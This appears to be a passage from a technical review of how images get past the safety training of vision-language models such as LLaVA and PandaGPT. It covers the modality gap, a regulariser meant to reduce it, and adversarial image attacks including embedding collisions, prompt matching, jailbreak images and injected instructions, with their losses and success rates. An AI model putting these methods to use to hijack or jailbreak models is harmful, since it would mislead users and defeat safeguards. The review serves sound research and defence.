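### The remedy, ReGap

A regulariser called ReGap is the study's more valuable evidence, because it changes the gap on purpose. During pretraining, when only the connector learns, Yang and colleagues add to the caption loss the mean squared distance between all m visual tokens v and all n token embeddings t of the same example:

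L_sim = (1/mn) Σₐ Σ_b ‖vₐ − t_b‖²

A factor fixed after a warm-up phase scales this term to the size of the caption loss. They describe the term as enforcing fine-grained matching between the modalities. A little algebra suggests otherwise. With v̄ and t̄ the two averages, and Var the mean squared distance of a group from its average,

L_sim = ‖v̄ − t̄‖² + Var(v) + Var(t)

The token embeddings are frozen, so Var(t) is constant. The connector can lower the term by moving the average visual token towards the average token embedding and by pulling the visual tokens closer to one another. The term does not pull any visual token towards a particular word. Because visual tokens start out much longer than token embeddings, the term at first acts mainly as a penalty on their length.

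The gap shrank considerably. For LLaVA-1.5-7B with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small added matrices, MIR fell from 3.35 to 2.27 after pretraining and from 3.81 to 1.85 after fine-tuning. The unsafe rates, in per cent, fell by less:

| Test | Vicuna-7B, text only | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B with ReGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| HADES, photographs from the web | 26.1 | 68.3 | 52.0 |
| HADES, generated images | 26.1 | 68.1 | 63.2 |
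| HADES, images altered by gradient | 26.1 | 59.1 | 48.0 |
| MM-SafetyBench, images | 2.6 | 31.4 | 29.8 |
| MM-SafetyBench, written words | 2.6 | 30.4 | 25.9 |
| MM-SafetyBench, images with written words | 2.6 | 36.4 | 36.4 |
| FigStep, requests as pictures of text | 0.5 | 59.0 | 58.8 |
| Average | 12.4 | 50.4 | 44.8 |

The largest improvement, 16.3 points, came on the photographs. Almost nothing changed on FigStep, where the request appears as writing in the picture. Other models improved more. The average fell from 39.5 to 30.6 for ShareGPT4V, and from 54.4 to 30.1 on the HADES tests for MiniGPT-4, which has a Q-Former. Combined with a hardened image encoder, ReGap brought LLaVA's average down to 33.5. That is still 2.7 times Vicuna's 12.4, although Yang and colleagues describe their combined results as on a par with text-only models.

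Performance fell only slightly. Averaging the ten benchmark scores in the published table gives a drop of half a point, though the table lists the drop as 1.1. The largest decline was in reading text in images, where the TextVQA score fell from 58.2 to 55.6. That would make sense if pulling visual tokens together erased some detail.

ReGap is an intervention, so the evidence goes beyond correlation. The regularised and unregularised LLaVA models have the same architecture and data, and the regularised one gave fewer unsafe answers. The effect appeared in three models with two kinds of connector, and it weakened when the regularisation term used fewer visual tokens. It is reasonable to conclude that the regulariser improves safety, at least on photographs.

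The term may not do so by closing the gap, because it also shortens the visual tokens and makes them more alike, and a model that receives less distinct information from a picture may behave more like its text-only parent. In the same study, LLaVA with ReGap had a smaller gap after fine-tuning than ShareGPT4V without it (1.85 against 2.53), but a higher unsafe rate on the photographs (52.0 against 47.2). Applying the term to the first three layers or the last layer reduced the unsafe rate on the photographs far less than applying it at the input, and slightly raised the rate on generated images. A cleaner experiment would shorten the visual tokens without changing their average direction, or change the direction without shortening them, and repeat each version with several seeds.

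The results also provide little evidence about images that an attacker optimises to match an embedding. Only one row of the table involves gradient-altered images, and those were optimised to produce harmful output in general. Yang and colleagues do not say whether they recomputed these images against the regularised model. If they reused images computed on the original, the improvement from 59.1 to 48.0 may partly reflect poor transfer between the models. A smaller gap could even help some attackers, since visual tokens closer to the vocabulary might make it possible to match a text target, but ReGap's evaluation doesn't test this.

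### Separation, lost detail and text-only safety training

A vision-language model that responds badly or unsafely to an image may have a geometric gap, but two other faults cause similar symptoms, and closing the gap doesn't fix either of them.

Visual detail can be lost before it reaches the language model. Fan and colleagues drew small objects and letters that each fitted into a single patch. Models could often name a letter's colour when the background matched it, but tended to report the background's colour when the two differed. Moving the patch's token closer to the text embeddings would not restore the letter's colour.

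In Hua and colleagues' accuracy test, replacing words with pictures lowered accuracy by 19.6 percentage points on average across 42 models, with a range from 4.2 to 47.4. Adding blank white images to the original text changed accuracy by no more than one point, so the extra visual tokens alone don't explain the loss. The drop was much smaller when each picture showed the missing word in writing than when it was a natural image. Hua and colleagues infer that most of the loss comes from recognising what natural images show, rather than from passing information along the visual route. These results are evidence against the connector being the main bottleneck for accuracy, though they don't separate the encoder's errors from the language model's. Among the open models whose training computation is known, ten times the computation was associated with a drop only 2.8 points smaller.

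Text-only safety training is a separate problem from misalignment. A model might place visual tokens perfectly among the text vectors and still have no training examples in which it should refuse because of something in a picture. FigStep comes close to this case. The model can read the writing in the picture, since it answers the request, and contextual matching suggests that visual tokens can represent written words well. Yet LLaVA's unsafe rate was 59.0 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent for Vicuna on text, and reducing the gap between visual tokens and text vectors did not remove this difference.

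Even that contrast overstates the image's effect. Yang and colleagues' text-only baseline is the original Vicuna, whereas LLaVA's Vicuna was further fine-tuned on visual instructions. Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the data is harmless. Giving LLaVA's language model the same requests as plain text would show how much of the rise from 12.4 to 50.4 per cent is due to visual tokens.

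## Aiming an image at the embedding of a text: LLaVA and PandaGPT

If an image's visual tokens equalled the token embeddings of "talk like a pirate", the language model would receive the same input as if a user had typed those words. Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) considered this attack in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* and listed it among the approaches that did not work for them. Their target models were the original LLaVA-7B, whose connector is a single matrix, and PandaGPT, which joins Vicuna to ImageBind, an encoder with a joint embedding space for images, text, sounds and other inputs.

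In their scenario the attacker has the model's weights but never talks to the model. An unsuspecting user receives the picture, perhaps by email, and asks a chatbot about it. Simply writing the instruction on the picture did not work with either model. The other idea was a collision between the image's representation and the prompt's:

E(x′) = T(w)

Here x′ is the altered image and T(w) is the sequence of token embeddings for the prompt w. The equation leaves out the connector for simplicity. In LLaVA the left side has to be W · E(x′), where W is the connector's matrix.

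Bagdasaryan and colleagues give three reasons why collisions are hard to produce or of little use. The first is the modality gap. The image encoder and the vocabulary table come from different models that were not trained to produce similar vectors, so they write that no image produces an embedding close to the prompt's. Second, an image may yield too few vectors. ImageBind condenses a whole picture into one vector, which takes up as much room in PandaGPT's input as a single token. Third, if the prompt's representation replaced the image's, the picture's content would be lost and the model could no longer discuss it with the user.

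PandaGPT represents an image as one visual token, which can't match the embeddings of a five-token sentence. LLaVA produces 256 visual tokens from an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so a short prompt fits easily and leaves more than 240 positions unused. Those positions could in principle still encode the picture, which weakens the objection about lost content, although the encoder's self-attention makes it hard to change a few patch vectors without changing the others.

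The argument for LLaVA now rests only on the modality gap, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues assert without measuring. They report no distances and no number of attempts, and a failed search cannot show that no such image exists. In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) say they confirmed the result through informal experiments, but they also give no figures. They word the result more cautiously, saying that they could not bring an image's embedding close enough to the prompt's to change the model's behaviour meaningfully.

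### What a single matrix can reach

A short calculation supports part of the claim for the original LLaVA. Let S be the set of all vectors W · v, where v is any 1024-dimensional vector. S is a subspace of at most 1024 dimensions in a 4096-dimensional space. For a token embedding t scaled to length one, the closest direction in S is that of its orthogonal projection Pt, and the highest cosine similarity any vector in S can have with t is the projection's length, ‖Pt‖.

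To estimate this length, choose the coordinate axes so that the first 1024 of them span S. The squares of t's 4096 coordinates add up to one. If t points in a random direction relative to S, each square is 1/4096 on average, and the 1024 that belong to S add up to about a quarter. Therefore

‖Pt‖ ≈ √(1024/4096) = 0.5

which is an angle of 60 degrees. With so many dimensions there is little variation around this value. The standard deviation is about 0.01, so nearly all random targets would have a ceiling between 0.48 and 0.52. Even the best match, with its length adjusted freely, misses the target by 87 per cent of the target's length. A bias vector added after the multiplication would contribute one more dimension and change almost nothing. For Vicuna-13B, which is 5120 wide, the ceiling is 0.45. LLaVA applies the same matrix to every patch, so the ceiling holds at every position.

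All this assumes that token embeddings are oriented randomly with respect to S, which may be wrong. Training on captions may have tilted S towards directions that matter for words. In that case, some targets would have a ceiling well above 0.5 and others probably a lower one. Anyone with LLaVA's weights could check by projecting all 32,000 vocabulary entries onto S, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues do not report such a test.

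Measurements on ordinary images don't settle this question. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) took 10,000 visual tokens from each of three LLaVA models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B, and found that their cosine similarities with token embeddings were concentrated near zero. The paper presents this as strong evidence that visual tokens occupy a nearly orthogonal subspace. But most vocabulary entries are unrelated to any given patch, and token embeddings are nearly orthogonal to one another, so the similarities across all pairs would cluster near zero even if every visual token exactly matched a token embedding. Ordinary images also use only a narrow part of S, so they don't show what the rest of it contains. Because S contains the opposite of each of its vectors, half of all pairs of points spread evenly over it would have a negative cosine similarity. *Centering before Pruning* (2026) found that only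 2.3 per cent of pairs of visual tokens did.

If the ceiling is near 0.5, an exact collision is impossible for the original LLaVA, but the attack could still work. Two random directions in 4096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016, so 0.5 is high in this space. A visual token that reached 0.5 with the entry for "green" would very probably be closer to "green" than to any of the other 31,999 entries. A nearest-entry search like the one Fan and colleagues use would then return "green".

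It is less clear whether the language model would treat such a vector as the word. *BASIC* (2025) replaced LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens with their nearest vocabulary entries and asked the model to describe the picture. In the published examples, the descriptions still fitted the pictures but were of lower quality, so the nearest words evidently keep much of the information needed to describe them. But the model in that test received the vocabulary entries themselves, whereas an attacker on the original LLaVA could supply only vectors at 60 degrees to them.

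The attacker controls only the pixels, which adds further restrictions. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, which is enough for a short prompt, since twelve tokens would fix only 12 × 1024 = 12,288 of the encoder's output numbers. But the encoder may not be able to produce every vector of 1024 numbers from real pictures, and a budget such as 8/255 limits its output to a region around its output for the original picture. The figure of 0.5 does not account for either restriction. A tight budget does not explain the failure of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, because they set no bound on the size of their perturbations.

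Counting dimensions doesn't give a ceiling like 0.5 for LLaVA-1.5, because the second layer of its connector lets the set of reachable embeddings curve. A straight wire stretched across a room is far from most points in it, but a long wire bent back and forth can pass close to all of them, though both are one-dimensional. An exact match with an arbitrary target is still unlikely, and how close an image can come has to be tested by experiment.

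### Images matched to captions in a joint embedding space

Two members of the same team were also among the authors of a study in which images matched texts almost perfectly. Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, attacked ImageBind and AudioCLIP, another encoder with a joint embedding space. Their targets were outputs of the text encoder, one vector for a whole caption. The attacker lowers the loss

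1 − cos( E_image(x + δ), E_text(y) )

by projected gradient descent, where y is the chosen text. For the main test they took 100 photographs from ImageNet, a collection of labelled images, and paired each at random with another label in the form "A photo of a …". They measured the cosine similarity between image and text, and checked whether the target label was the nearest of all the labels.

| Image and text | ImageBind: cosine | ImageBind: label nearest | AudioCLIP: cosine | AudioCLIP: label nearest |
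|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image, its own label | 0.29 | 67% | 0.14 | 27% |
| Unaltered image, random label | 0.09 | 0% | 0.07 | 1% |
| Altered within 1/255, random label | 0.57 | 93% | 0.36 | 90% |
| Altered within 4/255, random label | 0.87 | 100% | 0.65 | 100% |
| Altered within 16/255, random label | 0.96 | 100% | 0.78 | 100% |

When each colour value changed by at most one step in 255, the altered images were already closer to an unrelated label than ordinary photographs are to their own. *Unaligning Everything* (2024) reports a similar result for CLIP-type models. Its gradient method aligned ImageNet images with single-token texts in every case, without noticeable changes to the images.

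These results weaken the modality gap as an explanation for the failed collision. Joint embedding spaces also have a modality gap, and the 0.29 for matching pairs shows that ordinary images are far from their captions, yet the optimiser crossed that distance easily. Where ordinary images lie may be a poor guide to where altered ones can go. For the original LLaVA, the dimension of the subspace is a better reason to doubt an exact match.

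Attacking the joint space is also much easier than making an image collide with a prompt. A caption of any length has a single vector in the joint space, and contrastive training has made the image encoder sensitive to whatever distinguishes one caption from another. An image matches a label once it is nearer to that label than to the competing ones, and 0.57 was usually enough for this. To collide with a prompt, an image must produce one vector for each token, in the right order, in a space the image encoder reaches only through the connector. LLaVA's language model would not receive the vector that Zhang and colleagues optimise.

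PandaGPT's connector takes ImageBind's joint vector as input, so an image that matches a caption in ImageBind's space changes PandaGPT's only visual token. Zhang and colleagues tested this with thermal images, which they aligned with a text about an armed criminal at a perturbation budget of 16/255. They asked PandaGPT what was in each image, and GPT-4o judged whether the answer described anything unsafe. Their table reports 68 per cent for the altered images and 0 per cent for the originals, but the text of the paper gives 64 per cent for the altered images. The criterion is loose, since an answer could count by mentioning some other danger. Even so, PandaGPT responded when the target was a caption's ImageBind embedding, although it could not accommodate the token embeddings of a sentence.

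An ImageBind vector for "talk like a pirate" might work differently from the typed instruction. PandaGPT learned to treat such vectors as things to describe, so it might well say that it sees a picture of a pirate and keep answering in its usual style. Zhang and colleagues' test with PandaGPT concerns descriptions, not instructions. Bailey and colleagues make the same distinction when they contrast attacks that change the apparent content of an image with their own attempt to hide instructions in one.

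Zhang and colleagues also attacked encoders whose gradients they did not use. Images optimised on a version of CLIP with a vision transformer always succeeded against ImageBind, which was built from such a model, but succeeded in only 1 per cent of cases against AudioCLIP, whose image encoder has a different architecture. Optimising each image on CLIP models of both architectures at once raised the AudioCLIP figure to 90 per cent for a partly trained version, but the images did not transfer to the fully trained one. Against Titan, a proprietary embedding model from Amazon, 3 per cent of the images worked without refinement and 42 per cent worked after refinement through repeated queries. JPEG compression cut the success rate on ImageBind from 100 to 5 per cent, but the rate rose to 88 per cent when the attacker included an approximation of the compression in the optimisation.

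### Optimising for the answer

After the collision failed, Bagdasaryan and colleagues stopped specifying what the visual tokens should be. They minimised

L( M(q, x + δ), y* )

where M is the complete model, q is the user's question, y* is the answer that the attacker wants and L is the cross-entropy, which falls as the model assigns more probability to y*. The attacker does not know the question in advance and uses plausible ones such as "Can you describe this image?". During optimisation the model receives the correct beginning of y* at each step and has to predict only the next token.

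The output loss constrains the image far less than a collision does. A collision with a twelve-token prompt in Vicuna-7B requires matching 12 × 4096 = 49,152 numbers. The output loss only requires the right token to be probable at each step of the answer, and many sets of visual tokens may achieve that, including sets that resemble no words. The model can also retain information about the picture's content. In one published dialogue, LLaVA mentions a cow in its answers as instructed and still answers questions about the picture.

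Bagdasaryan and colleagues used the same loss to plant lasting instructions. The altered image makes the model say in its first answer that it will follow an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate. A chatbot feeds its earlier answers back into the language model with each new question, so from the second question onwards the input contains the instruction as ordinary text, with the matching token embeddings. The drawback for the attacker is that the user can read the instruction in the first answer. The paper presents these dialogues as proofs of concept and gives no success rates.

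Bailey and colleagues wanted the image to act like a prompt from the first question on. Their method, prompt matching, looks for an image x′ that satisfies

M(x′, q) ≈ M(I, p + q) for every question q

where p is the prompt to imitate and I is some unaltered image. The right side is what the model does when somebody types the prompt before the question. The attacker records its output probabilities for a large set of ordinary questions and optimises x′ to reproduce them, so the prompt's embeddings never appear in the loss. Bailey and colleagues use the full probabilities because the wording of most answers doesn't depend on the prompt. Told that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, a model still gives the same capital for the United States, but the probabilities behind its answer may shift slightly, and each shift carries some information about the prompt.

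Bailey and colleagues used that false fact in their experiment on a LLaVA model with LLaMA-2-13B-Chat as its language model. They optimised the image using 52,000 general instructions and 30,000 copies of requests to repeat the previous sentence, which presumably pushed the image to convey the prompt's wording. They then asked the model 20 questions whose answers depend on where the tower stands, and judged the answers by hand. The table compares the results with those of their simpler attack on the same model, in which the image must make the model output one fixed sentence exactly, whatever the question.

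| Budget | Fixed sentence | Imitated prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 85% |
| 64/255 | not reported | 70% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 40% |
| 16/255 | 99% | 10% |
| 8/255 | 99% | 5% |
| 4/255 | 94% | 0% |
| 2/255 | 0% | 0% |

Typing the prompt gave 100 per cent. The 5 per cent at 8/255 is one answer out of 20. The less constrained images made the model repeat the claim and also name the Tiber when asked which river runs beside the tower.

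An image can thus reproduce a text prompt's effect through LLaVA's connector without being optimised to match the prompt's embedding, but this takes a lot of visible noise. Forcing a fixed sentence worked with pixel changes of up to 4/255, whereas imitating the prompt needed changes of up to 64/255, a quarter of the full range, to succeed 70 per cent of the time. The experiment covers one prompt, so others may be easier or harder to imitate. Bailey and colleagues don't report how close the optimised visual tokens came to the prompt's token embeddings, so it is unclear whether those tokens resembled word embeddings.

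A paper from NeurIPS 2025 takes control of the output further. Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, call their attack VMA (Vision-language model Manipulation Attack). It maximises the probability of a chosen output sequence on LLaVA, Qwen2-VL, Phi3 and DeepSeek-VL, with budgets from 4/255 to 16/255. When they first tried ordinary projected gradient descent on LLaVA, with random pairs of prompts and images, it failed. They blame the abrupt step that pushes pixel values back inside the budget, and replaced it with a smooth function that can't leave the permitted range:

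x′ = l + σ(z) · (u − l)

The bounds l and u are the lowest and highest permitted values of each pixel, and σ maps any number to the interval from zero to one. The attacker optimises z with Adam, which keeps running averages of past gradients and their squares. On Phi3, the smooth function and the running averages together raised the success rate from 71 to 96 per cent and cut the average number of steps from 104 to 26.

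For each model they combined five prompts, ten images and ten target outputs. They report an average success rate of 90.25 per cent, though the figures in their table average 90.75. The rows for Phi3 and DeepSeek-VL are identical for four of the five prompts, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. Either way, an attacker who has the weights appears able to control short outputs exactly in several model families. This gets harder as the target grows longer, and the images transfer poorly between architectures. The same loss also covers aims that have no obvious text embedding to match, such as delaying the end-of-answer token until the model has produced 10,000 others.

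The paper's theoretical argument is less convincing. It derives a smaller guaranteed-safe radius for changes to images than for changes to text and concludes that models are more sensitive to images. But the image radius measures changes in pixel values, while the text radius measures changes in word embeddings, so a smaller image radius doesn't by itself mean that images are easier to attack.

VMA's difficulties with LLaVA suggest that a standard optimiser can fail where a better one succeeds almost every time. The failed attempts in 2023 to match a prompt's embedding may therefore be partly due to weak optimisation. A new attempt could measure how close the visual tokens get to the embedding. No optimiser can move the original LLaVA's visual tokens outside their subspace, but on LLaVA-1.5 a better one might make a real difference.

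### Written words and embedding distance

The 2023 models' failure to follow instructions written on a picture has not aged well. Newer models read text in images, and researchers at Cisco tested whether closeness between such an image and its text predicts obedience. Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, rendered 1,000 requests from a safety benchmark as black text on white at twelve font sizes. They gave the images to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral-Large-3 and Qwen3-VL-4B with a neutral instruction to follow the text. GPT-4o judged whether the model had complied. For each image they also computed

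d = ‖ E_image(I)/‖E_image(I)‖ − E_text(p)/‖E_text(p)‖ ‖

where I is the rendered image and p its text, using two separate embedding models, JinaCLIP and Qwen3-VL-Embedding. Since both vectors have length one, d² = 2 − 2 cos, and a smaller distance means a higher cosine similarity. Some of the results, with success rates in per cent:

| Font size | JinaCLIP distance | GPT-4o | Claude | Mistral | Qwen3-VL |
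|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pixels | 1.265 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 15.0 | 23.9 |
| 8 pixels | 1.242 | 3.5 | 10.5 | 67.9 | 40.8 |
| 10 pixels | 1.192 | 6.4 | 21.6 | 73.5 | 43.1 |
| 20 pixels | 1.115 | 7.7 | 16.4 | 73.8 | 48.2 |
| 28 pixels | 1.090 | 5.7 | 18.0 | 74.5 | 46.0 |
| Typed text | | 35.6 | 46.6 | 85.0 | 48.9 |

Across the twelve font sizes, the correlation between distance and success ranged from −0.71 to −0.93, depending on the models. Blurring, rotating or otherwise degrading the images gave similar correlations. Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest that when an image's vector resembles that of its text, the model may effectively process the image as text.

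Most of the correlation across font sizes comes from text that is too small to read. Without the 6- and 8-pixel fonts, the correlations between JinaCLIP distance and success rate in the full table are −0.57 for Qwen3-VL, −0.13 for Mistral, +0.21 for GPT-4o and +0.80 for Claude, and the other embedding model gives the same signs. Among legible images, a smaller distance went with slightly less success for two of the four models. Legibility affects both distance and success rate, and could explain the overall correlation by itself. The distances also come from joint embedding spaces outside the attacked models, so they don't measure how close any visual token came to a token embedding.

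A correlation can't show whether reducing the distance would make the attack work better, so two of the researchers, Balakrishnan and Mendapara, tested this in *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes* (2026). They took images of text that were small, rotated, blurred or otherwise degraded, and altered them within a limit of 32/255 to bring their embeddings closer to that of the same text. They optimised the images over four embedding models at once, including CLIP and the two from the earlier study, without using the target models. They selected 50 test requests that GPT-4o and Claude had both followed as typed text but not as degraded images.

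Claude's success rate rose from 0 to 28 per cent on heavily blurred images and from 0 to 22 per cent on text rotated by 90 degrees. GPT-4o's rose by 16 percentage points on rotated text but only 2 on the smallest font. The rate could fall for models that already complied often. On images combining blur, noise and low contrast, it fell from 86 to 74 per cent for Mistral and from 76 to 64 per cent for Qwen3-VL.

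Balakrishnan and Mendapara sorted the failures by type, and GPT-4o's results on the smallest font are the most informative. Before the optimisation, GPT-4o could not read the text in 35 of its 50 failures and refused in 10. Afterwards there were 10 reading failures, 28 refusals and one success. The model could now read the altered images, but it mostly declined the requests. On rotated text, Claude's refusals fell from 27 to 19, so the perturbation may also have weakened refusal, or Claude may have read the requests differently.

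Selecting 50 requests that had each failed once on GPT-4o and Claude exaggerates the gains somewhat, because models that answer with some randomness would probably comply with a few of them on a second try. Balakrishnan and Mendapara report no comparison with repeated attempts or with random noise of the same size. Their images also already contained the words they were optimised to match, so the perturbation restored an existing message. Making a photograph of a bicycle match the same words would probably be much harder.

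## Text targets compared with picture targets: experiments from 2023 to 2026

An optimised image may fail to match a text target because of the optimiser, the perturbation budget or the model. Testing the same attack with both text and picture targets removes much of this uncertainty. In *Jailbreak in Pieces*, Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023) made this comparison on LLaVA and found that text targets almost never worked, while picture targets usually did. The difference was much smaller in later tests where the attack only had to produce a false caption, so the poor results for text targets do not apply to every attack.

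### Four targets and one loss

Shayegani and colleagues tried to jailbreak the model, meaning to get answers that its safety training should have prevented. They split each request between a vague typed question about the objects in an image and the image itself, which supplied the subject. In a harmless version, the question might ask for a song about those objects, and the attacker would alter a photograph of a bicycle so that LLaVA takes it for a tractor.

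They look for the altered image x′ by minimising

‖h − E(x′)‖

where h is the target embedding and E is CLIP's image encoder. The gradient passes through CLIP and nothing else, so the attacker needs neither the connector nor the language model. For the text target, h is the output of CLIP's text encoder. The three picture targets are outputs of the image encoder: one for a picture of objects, one for a picture of written words, and one for a picture with both.

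CLIP's single vector for a whole text differs from the sequence of token embeddings that Bagdasaryan and colleagues had failed to match. The notation in *Jailbreak in Pieces* obscures this difference because it places LLaVA's projected image features and the output of a text encoder in one "joint embedding space".

The test covered eight categories of content that OpenAI prohibits. For each category, Shayegani and colleagues made eight altered images, presumably two per kind of target, and wrote two vague questions. They ran every combination of image and question 25 times on each of two models, for a total of 6,400 queries. The models were LLaVA with Vicuna-13B and LLaMA-Adapter V2, an open model built on the smaller LLaMA-7B. Three annotators judged the answers and agreed closely (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.90). The main text describes them as volunteers who did not know the targets, but an appendix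 says that the authors did all the labelling. An answer counted as a success only if it supplied what the question asked for, so refusals and descriptions of the subject did not count.

| Target | LLaVA | LLaMA-Adapter V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Picture of written words | 84.9% | 60.4% |
| Picture of objects | 84.9% | 60.8% |
| Picture of both | 87.0% | 63.3% |

If the images were split evenly, each percentage is based on 800 answers, and LLaVA's 0.7 per cent is six of them. Those 800 answers came from only 16 images, so they are far from independent, but the difference is still too large and too consistent to be chance. In every category on LLaVA, the text target scored at most 2 per cent and the picture targets at least 71. Shayegani and colleagues attribute LLaMA-Adapter V2's lower rates to its weaker understanding of images and warn against reading them as a sign of safety.

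The percentages are not comparable with results at 8/255 because the published algorithm has no step that limits how much a pixel may change. It starts from noise, a white background or an ordinary picture and runs until the distance falls below about 0.3.

Shayegani and colleagues also ran harmless tests, though only with picture targets. In one, the user made an ordinary request, such as for a cover letter or a message about groceries, and the attack succeeded if the hidden subject appeared in the reply. LLaVA's success rates were 75 to 81 per cent. In another, the target was a picture of a written instruction, and the user asked the model to read the text in the image. When the instruction was "speak like a pirate", LLaVA followed it in 12 per cent of 100 attempts at the normal sampling temperature and in 62 per cent when the temperature was close to zero, which makes the answers less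 random. A picture of written words can therefore carry an instruction through LLaVA's connector, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues could not achieve with token embeddings. The method is unreliable, partly because LLaVA often reads a written instruction correctly without following it, even when the words are visible in the image.

### Why matching the encoder is enough

Let a be the encoder's vector for one patch of the altered image and b the vector for the same patch of the target picture. In the original LLaVA, the connector multiplies both by the matrix W, and

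‖W·a − W·b‖ ≤ σ_max(W)·‖a − b‖

σ_max(W), the largest singular value of W, is the greatest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. The inequality holds because W·a − W·b equals W·(a − b). If the attacker reduces the distance between a and b to a tenth, the upper limit on the distance between the visual tokens also falls to a tenth, and at zero the tokens are identical. The attacker doesn't need to know W to reduce this limit. The two-layer connector of LLaVA-1.5 has a similar limit, with a factor of 1.13 · σ_max(W₂) · σ_max(W₁), because the bias vectors cancel and the slope of GELU never exceeds about 1.13.

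A toy encoder with two pixels and two outputs shows how the optimiser reduces the distance. Take

M = [[3, −1], [1, 2]], x = (0.5, 0.5), target = (1.2, 1.4)

The encoder's output is M·x = (1.0, 1.5), which misses the target by (−0.2, 0.1). The squared distance is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. Its gradient with respect to the pixels is 2Mᵀ(−0.2, 0.1) = (−1.0, 0.8), so raising the first pixel and lowering the second will reduce the distance. A signed step of 0.03 gives x = (0.53, 0.47). The output becomes (1.12, 1.47), and the squared distance drops to 0.0064 + 0.0049 = 0.0113.

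With a budget of 0.03, the attack can go no further, because both pixels have moved as far as the budget allows and no other permitted point is closer to the target embedding. Without a budget, the pixels (0.543, 0.429) would match the target exactly, as the target picture itself does in a real attack.

The inequality applies to patch vectors, because LLaVA's connector receives those. Shayegani and colleagues compared text and picture targets under one loss, which is only possible in CLIP's joint embedding space, so they presumably matched the single vector for the whole image. They argue that LLaVA cannot distinguish the altered image from the target picture because it processes only CLIP's output. Matching whole-image vectors doesn't guarantee that the patch vectors match, though the high success rates suggest that they came reasonably close.

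*VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) altered images to spoil a model's answers, without aiming for any target. It compared disturbing the encoder's class token, from which CLIP computes its whole-image vector, with disturbing the patch vectors. On COCO photographs, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 115.5 without an attack on CIDEr, which measures how much captions overlap with captions that people wrote. With a budget of 4/255, attacking the class token lowered the score to 25.5, and attacking the patch vectors lowered it to 7.1. Disturbing the whole-image vector thus disturbs the patch vectors too, but less effectively than attacking them directly.

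Mei and colleagues also offer a proof, but it is weaker evidence than the direct comparison of caption scores. They conclude from it that a disturbance aimed at the class token reaches the n patch vectors at no more than about 3/√n of its size, which is less than a fifth for 256 patches. The proof simplifies the encoder to one layer with nearly uniform attention and assumes that a certain weight matrix has a norm close to 1. They measured a norm of 1.23, which raises the limit in their formula to almost 4/√n.

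### Text targets that worked

A few months before *Jailbreak in Pieces*, Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, had compared the same two kinds of target for ordinary captions. Their attack is known as AttackVLM. Each text target was a caption c from COCO, such as a description of a bird in snow. To get a picture target, they had an image generator, Stable Diffusion, draw the caption. With T for the text encoder and G for the generator, the attacker maximises one of two dot products within a budget of 8/255:

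text target: E(x′)·T(c)

picture target: E(x′)·E(G(c))

Zhao and colleagues call the first method MF-it, for matching image features to text features, and the second MF-ii. They introduced MF-ii because earlier research had suggested that such models treat a sentence much like an unordered bag of words, which would make similarity between image and text an unreliable guide.

On the encoders used to compute the images, text targets gave much higher similarity to the chosen caption than picture targets did. With CLIP ViT-B/32, an unrelated photograph had a similarity of 0.142 with the caption, and the generated picture had 0.313. An image altered to match that picture scored 0.302, and an image altered to match the caption itself scored 0.570.

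The order reversed when Zhao and colleagues showed the images to complete vision-language models. They asked each model what the image contained and again used CLIP's text encoders to measure how similar its answer was to the chosen caption. Unaltered images score well above zero because any two captions are somewhat similar.

| Model | Unaltered image | Text target | Picture target |
|---|---|---|---|
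| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.483 | 0.543 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 |

BLIP-2's scores for text targets match those of the older model BLIP to the third decimal in all six columns of the original table, so one set is probably a copying error. Neither kind of target had a noticeable effect on LLaVA. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the text-target images overfit to the similarity score of the encoder used to produce them. They improved the picture-target images by querying the attacked model and estimating each gradient from the wording of its answers to 100 slightly varied images. This raised LLaVA's score from 0.400 to 0.542.

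Those images had to transfer from one encoder to another, so the change of encoder could explain the failures on LLaVA. In *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) removed this obstacle by computing each image on the same pretrained vision encoder that the attacked model contains. They reran both methods as baselines for their own attack, which uses a Q-Former and scored higher. The budget was again 8/255, with 200 steps. They call the setting black-box, although the attacker has exact gradients for everything up to the connector.

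They ran two tests. For captions, they used 1,000 photographs and had GPT-4 sort each answer into fully successful, merely wrong or unaffected, counting only the first group. This criterion comes from *Chain of Attack* (2024), another study of targeted attacks. For questions, they took 1,065 cases from the GQA benchmark in which every model had answered correctly before the attack. GPT-4o invented a false answer to each, for example a different colour for somebody's coat, and an attack succeeded if the model gave exactly that answer. The success rates are in per cent:

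| Model | Captions: text target | Captions: picture target | Questions: text target | Questions: picture target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 60.8 | 69.3 | 70.2 | 64.0 |
| InstructBLIP | 59.9 | 66.3 | 59.4 | 57.7 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 59.9 | 72.6 | 59.0 | 57.4 |
| LLaVA | 37.6 | 47.3 | 47.0 | 46.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 28.7 | 34.2 | 40.2 | 39.3 |

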